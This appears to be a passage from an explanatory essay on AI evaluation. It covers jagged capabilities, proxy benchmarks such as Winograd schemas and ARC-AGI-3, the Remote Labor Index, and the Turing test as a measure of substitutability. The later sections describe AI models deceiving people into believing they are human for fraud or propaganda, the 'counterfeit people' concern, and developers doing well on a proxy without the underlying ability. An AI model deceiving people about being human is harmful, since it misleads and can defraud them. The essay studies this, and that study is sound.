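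The two sides may also be describing the same machine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". "Jagged" means that a model is far better than people at some things and worse at others that seem no harder. The Remote Labor Index shows the same pattern, since models were no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken professionals longer. They can finish in minutes some programming and digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. A test of almost any single ability will therefore overstate or understate what such a machine can do overall.

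The tests that replaced the Turing test have partly repeated its history. Programs solved Winograd schemas without having general ability, and researchers stopped using the schemas as a serious test. Models have reached the top of ARC-AGI-3, but its makers say this doesn't settle whether the models have general intelligence. Like the Turing test, both are proxies, and developers can find a way to do well on a proxy without producing the other abilities it is meant to indicate.

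Tests of paid work are better in this respect because they sample the abilities that people want to know about. The Remote Labor Index scores models on 230 private projects and has published only its other ten. A model trained to do well on those 230 by someone who hasn't seen them will probably be able to do a lot of freelance work. The sample leaves out tutoring and teamwork and may be too narrow in other ways, and models may one day complete nearly all of the projects. But a machine that did so would have shown that it could do a wide range of skilled work, which a five-minute chat can't show.

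### What imitation tests are still good for

A machine's ability to pass for a person matters even if it is a poor measure of intelligence. Jones and Bergen describe the Turing test as a measure of *substitutability*, or whether a machine can take a person's place in a conversation without the other person noticing. They also call it a direct measure of a model's ability to deceive, since a judge who picks the machine wrongly believes it is human.

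These questions matter to anyone worried about fraud, fake accounts or propaganda. A fraudster's program needs to keep a stranger convinced for a few minutes that it is human, and no benchmark of mathematics or freelance work measures that. Jones and Bergen suggest that tests lasting an hour or more would better show how well a model could keep up a long deception.

The results don't transfer directly to real life. Judges in a three-party test know that one witness is a machine and are trying to find it, while the target of a fraud usually has no such warning. This suggests that deceiving people is easier outside the laboratory. But participants in a Turing test risk only losing a game, whereas a fraudster wants something such as money or a password, and asking for it may arouse suspicion.

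Jones and Bergen also worry about what happens if people can no longer assume that a friendly stranger is human. They borrow the term "counterfeit people" from Dennett, the philosopher who had defended the Turing test as a quick probe for intelligence. They argue that imitation companionship could reduce the value of real companionship, just as counterfeit money makes people trust real money less. People might also spend more time with the imitations, they add, which would give the companies that control the imitations influence over what those people think.

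Passing for a human in conversation is also a narrower ability than replacing a worker. A program on a support line might seem human to every caller and still be unable to correct a bill. The Remote Labor Index has the opposite gap, because it leaves out projects that involve talking with a client. An employer who wanted to replace a tutor with a machine would need to know whether it could teach and how students would respond to it, and neither kind of test measures both.
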